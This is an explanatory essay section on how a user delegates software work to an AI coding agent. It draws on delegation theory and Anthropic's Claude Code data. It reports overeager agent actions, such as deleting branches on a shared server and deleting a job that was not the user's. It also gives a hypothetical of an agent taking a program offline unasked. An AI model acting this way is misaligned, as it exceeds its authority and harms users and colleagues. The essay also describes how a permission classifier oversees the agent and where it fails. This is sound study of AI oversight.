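Once Anna decides to delegate, she must still choose how much of the method to leave open, who will check the work, when she wants reports, and what she can do if a report is bad. These choices are easier to see in a job with many steps than in a single booking. Suppose Anna also maintains the travel office's booking program, which shows the wrong arrival date for overnight flights. She asks a coding agent to fix this. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and change files, run commands and test the result.

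### How open the task is and who checks it

Anna could tell the agent exactly which line to replace and what to put there. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this closed delegation, and it leaves the agent nothing to decide. At the other extreme, she could ask only for correct arrival dates. In between, she could name the file and leave the change to the agent. She could also dictate the new line but leave the timing open by adding "release it when it's ready", in which case the agent has to judge what counts as ready.

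Open delegation lets the agent use local knowledge that the delegator lacks. Anna may know how to calculate an arrival date but not that four other parts of the program use the same line. The agent will find that out when it reads the code.

Someone who leaves a task open also delegates the search for a plan and the choice between plans. Anna therefore has to trust the agent to find a workable plan, choose well, keep to its choice and check its own results. If she trusts it with only some of these, she can take back just the doubtful part, for example by asking to see a plan before the agent writes any code. The single degree of trust she used to decide whether to delegate helps little here, because she needs to know which component is weak. The weak component may also differ from task to task. *Assistant or Actor?*, a 2026 study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that their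 trust varied by task and that they seemed to withdraw it for actions that were irreversible and visible to others.

The agent can check its own work by running tests, but if it has misunderstood time zones, its tests may contain the same mistake. A colleague or a second program can review the change, or Anna can read it herself. She can also skip the check, which is reasonable for a draft she can throw away but not for a program that is taking bookings.

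Falcone and Castelfranchi say that an agent becomes more autonomous as the delegator specifies less, leaves it more decisions, and gives up checks or hands them to the agent. They don't list handing checks to a third party, so the delegator can stop checking without making the agent more autonomous, as long as someone else takes over the checks.

### When reports come and what they allow

In *Tuning the Agent Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish reports at fixed times from reports at stages of the work. Anna could ask for a message every half hour, or for one when the agent has found the cause, one when it has changed the code, and one before it releases the change.

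With half-hourly messages, Anna would learn of a mistake about 15 minutes after it happened, on average. She would also notice if the agent got stuck in one stage, which she might never learn if it reported only at the end of each stage. But the agent could send a reassuring message and release a faulty change five minutes later. A report before release would reach her before the fault affected anyone. She might ask for a report before any step that is hard to undo, and set a time limit for the other stages.

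A report is of little use unless she can act on it. The same paper lists five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What Anna might do |
|---|---|
| Stopping the task | End the job and leave the dates as they are |
| Substitution | Write the difficult part of the fix herself |
| Correcting the task | Learn that the airline's data are at fault, and ask the agent to work on those instead |
| Making the task more or less specific | Forbid changes outside one file, or lift that restriction |
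| Repair with added actions | Keep the fix, but have the agent also send corrected confirmations to people who have already booked |

Stopping is the simplest of these interventions, but it doesn't give Anna correct dates. If the agent has converted half of the stored bookings to a new format, stopping may also leave the program worse than before. Substitution works only if she can do the job herself. If she delegated because she can't write the code, she has to rely on the other interventions or find another agent.

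### Adjusting the delegation during the work

Anna doesn't have to settle all this at the start. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) describe adjustable autonomy in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, where either side can widen or narrow the delegation during the work. They trace the delegator's adjustments to a crisis of trust, as when a bad report leads Anna to demand a plan. The agent adjusts its own autonomy when it trusts itself or the circumstances more or less than she does. If the code is messier than either of them expected, the agent may come back with a question instead of a fix.

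An agent can also do more than Anna asked, or something different. In the 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi call it literal help if the agent corrects only the arrival dates. It gives overhelp if it also corrects the hotel check-in dates, which contain the same error. It gives critical help if it corrects the arrival dates by changing the plan, perhaps by replacing all the code that handles dates. It gives hyper-critical help if it leaves the task undone and serves an interest that Anna hadn't considered, for example by taking the program offline because it exposes passport numbers.

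Anna may welcome such help. Falcone and Castelfranchi think the agent is normally entitled to give it, meaning that both sides know the delegator won't object. When she does object, they call the conflict collaborative, because the agent caused it while trying to serve her. The agent may have failed to coordinate with others, for example if a colleague was already replacing the date code. Anna may disagree about the result, because she knows the new code fails for flights across the date line. Or she may think the decision wasn't the agent's to make, even if the idea was good.

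Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports conflicts of this kind and calls the behaviour "overeager". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

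In *Redefining User Expectations*, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2023) tested reactions to unrequested help at a museum in Rome. They had 84 visitors ask a small humanoid robot for a virtual tour of art from a period they liked. Each visitor took two tours. For one, the robot gave literal help and chose the most important works from that period. For the other, it gave critical help, adding important works from other periods and avoiding simulated crowds that the visitor would have disliked. Critical help raised satisfaction with the tour by about 12 per cent in the researchers' statistical model, but lowered satisfaction with the robot's behaviour by about 9 per cent.

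The experiment is weak evidence that people can like what an agent produces and dislike how it behaved, though they might well do so. The gain in satisfaction with the tour was significant only among visitors who received critical help first. The 12 per cent is an estimate for visitors equally satisfied with the robot's behaviour, so it leaves out any enjoyment lost because the behaviour annoyed them. Visitors also rated their satisfaction with the behaviour by comparing the robot's choice with the artistic habits they had described, which favours a robot that kept to those habits.

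An agent that goes beyond its instructions also has to judge how well it understands the delegator. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) designed an experiment to show that a robot can keep users satisfied even as its ability to understand them gets worse, provided it learns how much to trust that ability.

An agent may infer a user's goal correctly and still lack permission to act on it. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses whether a user has consented when a robot acts on an inferred goal without being asked. It cites a study of 373 people in which the robot's competence was the main reason for delegating to it, and warns that people may hand over authority because an agent seems capable, without considering what they have agreed to. *Assistant or Actor?* calls the resulting dissatisfaction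 "delegation regret", which users feel when the output is correct but the agent did more than they meant to authorize.

### Signs of too little and too much control

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone's Hawaii paper, a delegator with too much confidence relies on an incompetent agent, leaves it choices that it can't handle, and checks too little, so she repairs faults late and with more effort. A delegator with too little confidence passes over good agents, demands too much proof, and loses time on checks that interfere with the work. She also specifies so much that the agent can't use its own skill or its knowledge of the situation.

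Anna has probably checked too little if she first hears of a wrong date from a stranded traveller, and she is checking too much if the agent has to wait for her permission to open each file. A single failure is weak evidence of too little checking, though, because when checks take time, even the best level of checking lets some faults through. A delegator who never sees a failure may therefore be checking too much.

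Castelfranchi and Falcone also say to stop gathering evidence about the agent when the resources needed to gather more would outweigh its value to the decision. Suppose Anna expects 20 changes from the coding agent this year. Reading a change takes her 10 minutes and, for simplicity, catches every fault. Each fault that gets through takes up 200 minutes of her time. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent is good, with faults in 2 per cent of its changes, and a 20 per cent chance that it is poor, with faults in 20 per cent.

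She expects to lose about 11 minutes on each change she doesn't read and 10 on each one she does, so she reads them all. If she knew for certain which kind of agent she had, she could stop reading a good agent's work. Her expected loss would fall to 5.2 minutes per change, saving 96 minutes over the year, so an hour-long trial that gave her that certainty would be worth running. Once she is 99 per cent sure that the agent is good, she no longer reads its changes, and another hour-long trial would not be worthwhile because certainty would save her only about 6 minutes.

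The rule applies only to evidence about the agent. Even if Anna learns nothing new about the agent from a check, the check may still be worthwhile as corrective control.

### How users of Claude Code changed their oversight

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people made these choices with Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it has an interest in how the figures look, but it also has records that outsiders lack.

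More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. This explains both trends. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one beforehand and seldom needs to interrupt, so some of the added interruptions may replace refusals. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, put more weight on how small the increase was, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the figures don't show whether they were watching during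 those turns.

The trends have other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

Users' reasons for interrupting resemble the interventions that Falcone and Castelfranchi list. In 32 per cent of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 7 per cent, the user wanted to take the next step personally, which is substitution, and in 5 per cent the user changed the requirements. In another 17 per cent, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

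The agent also handed decisions back to the user. When it stopped on its own, 35 per cent of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Falcone and Castelfranchi described this adjustment from the agent's side. However, Anthropic used Claude itself to classify the reasons for stopping, and warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

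### Whether trust replaced control

Requiring approval for every action gives a user less control than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The high approval rate could be correct, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

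The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the number of requests grew. Too much and too little control, which Castelfranchi and Falcone treat as opposite errors, occurred together here because the testers had so many requests to check that they hardly checked any.

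An automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and on 14 August 2026 began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approval requests go to the user again.

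When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the system on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the system let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but had treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as consent. It misjudged whether the agent was entitled to act, a question that Falcone and Castelfranchi identified as a source of conflict. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

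In auto mode, a third party, the classifier, checks the agent in place of the user, so the mode isn't evidence that trust has replaced control. By Falcone and Castelfranchi's criteria, this change alone doesn't make the agent more autonomous. Users now have to trust the classifier, or Anthropic's account of it, but they needn't trust the agent more than before. Because a new default changes how people work without changing what they believe, many users probably never made a decision about it.

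The case for replacement is stronger where users removed the checks themselves. Before the change, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Some of those users may have trusted the agent, while others may just have been tired of clicking. Some probably still checked the work later, by reading the finished code before using it. The figures therefore show that control changed form in many sessions and perhaps disappeared in some. To learn how much of this was due to trust, Anthropic would have to ask users what they expected of the agent and find out whether they read its work.
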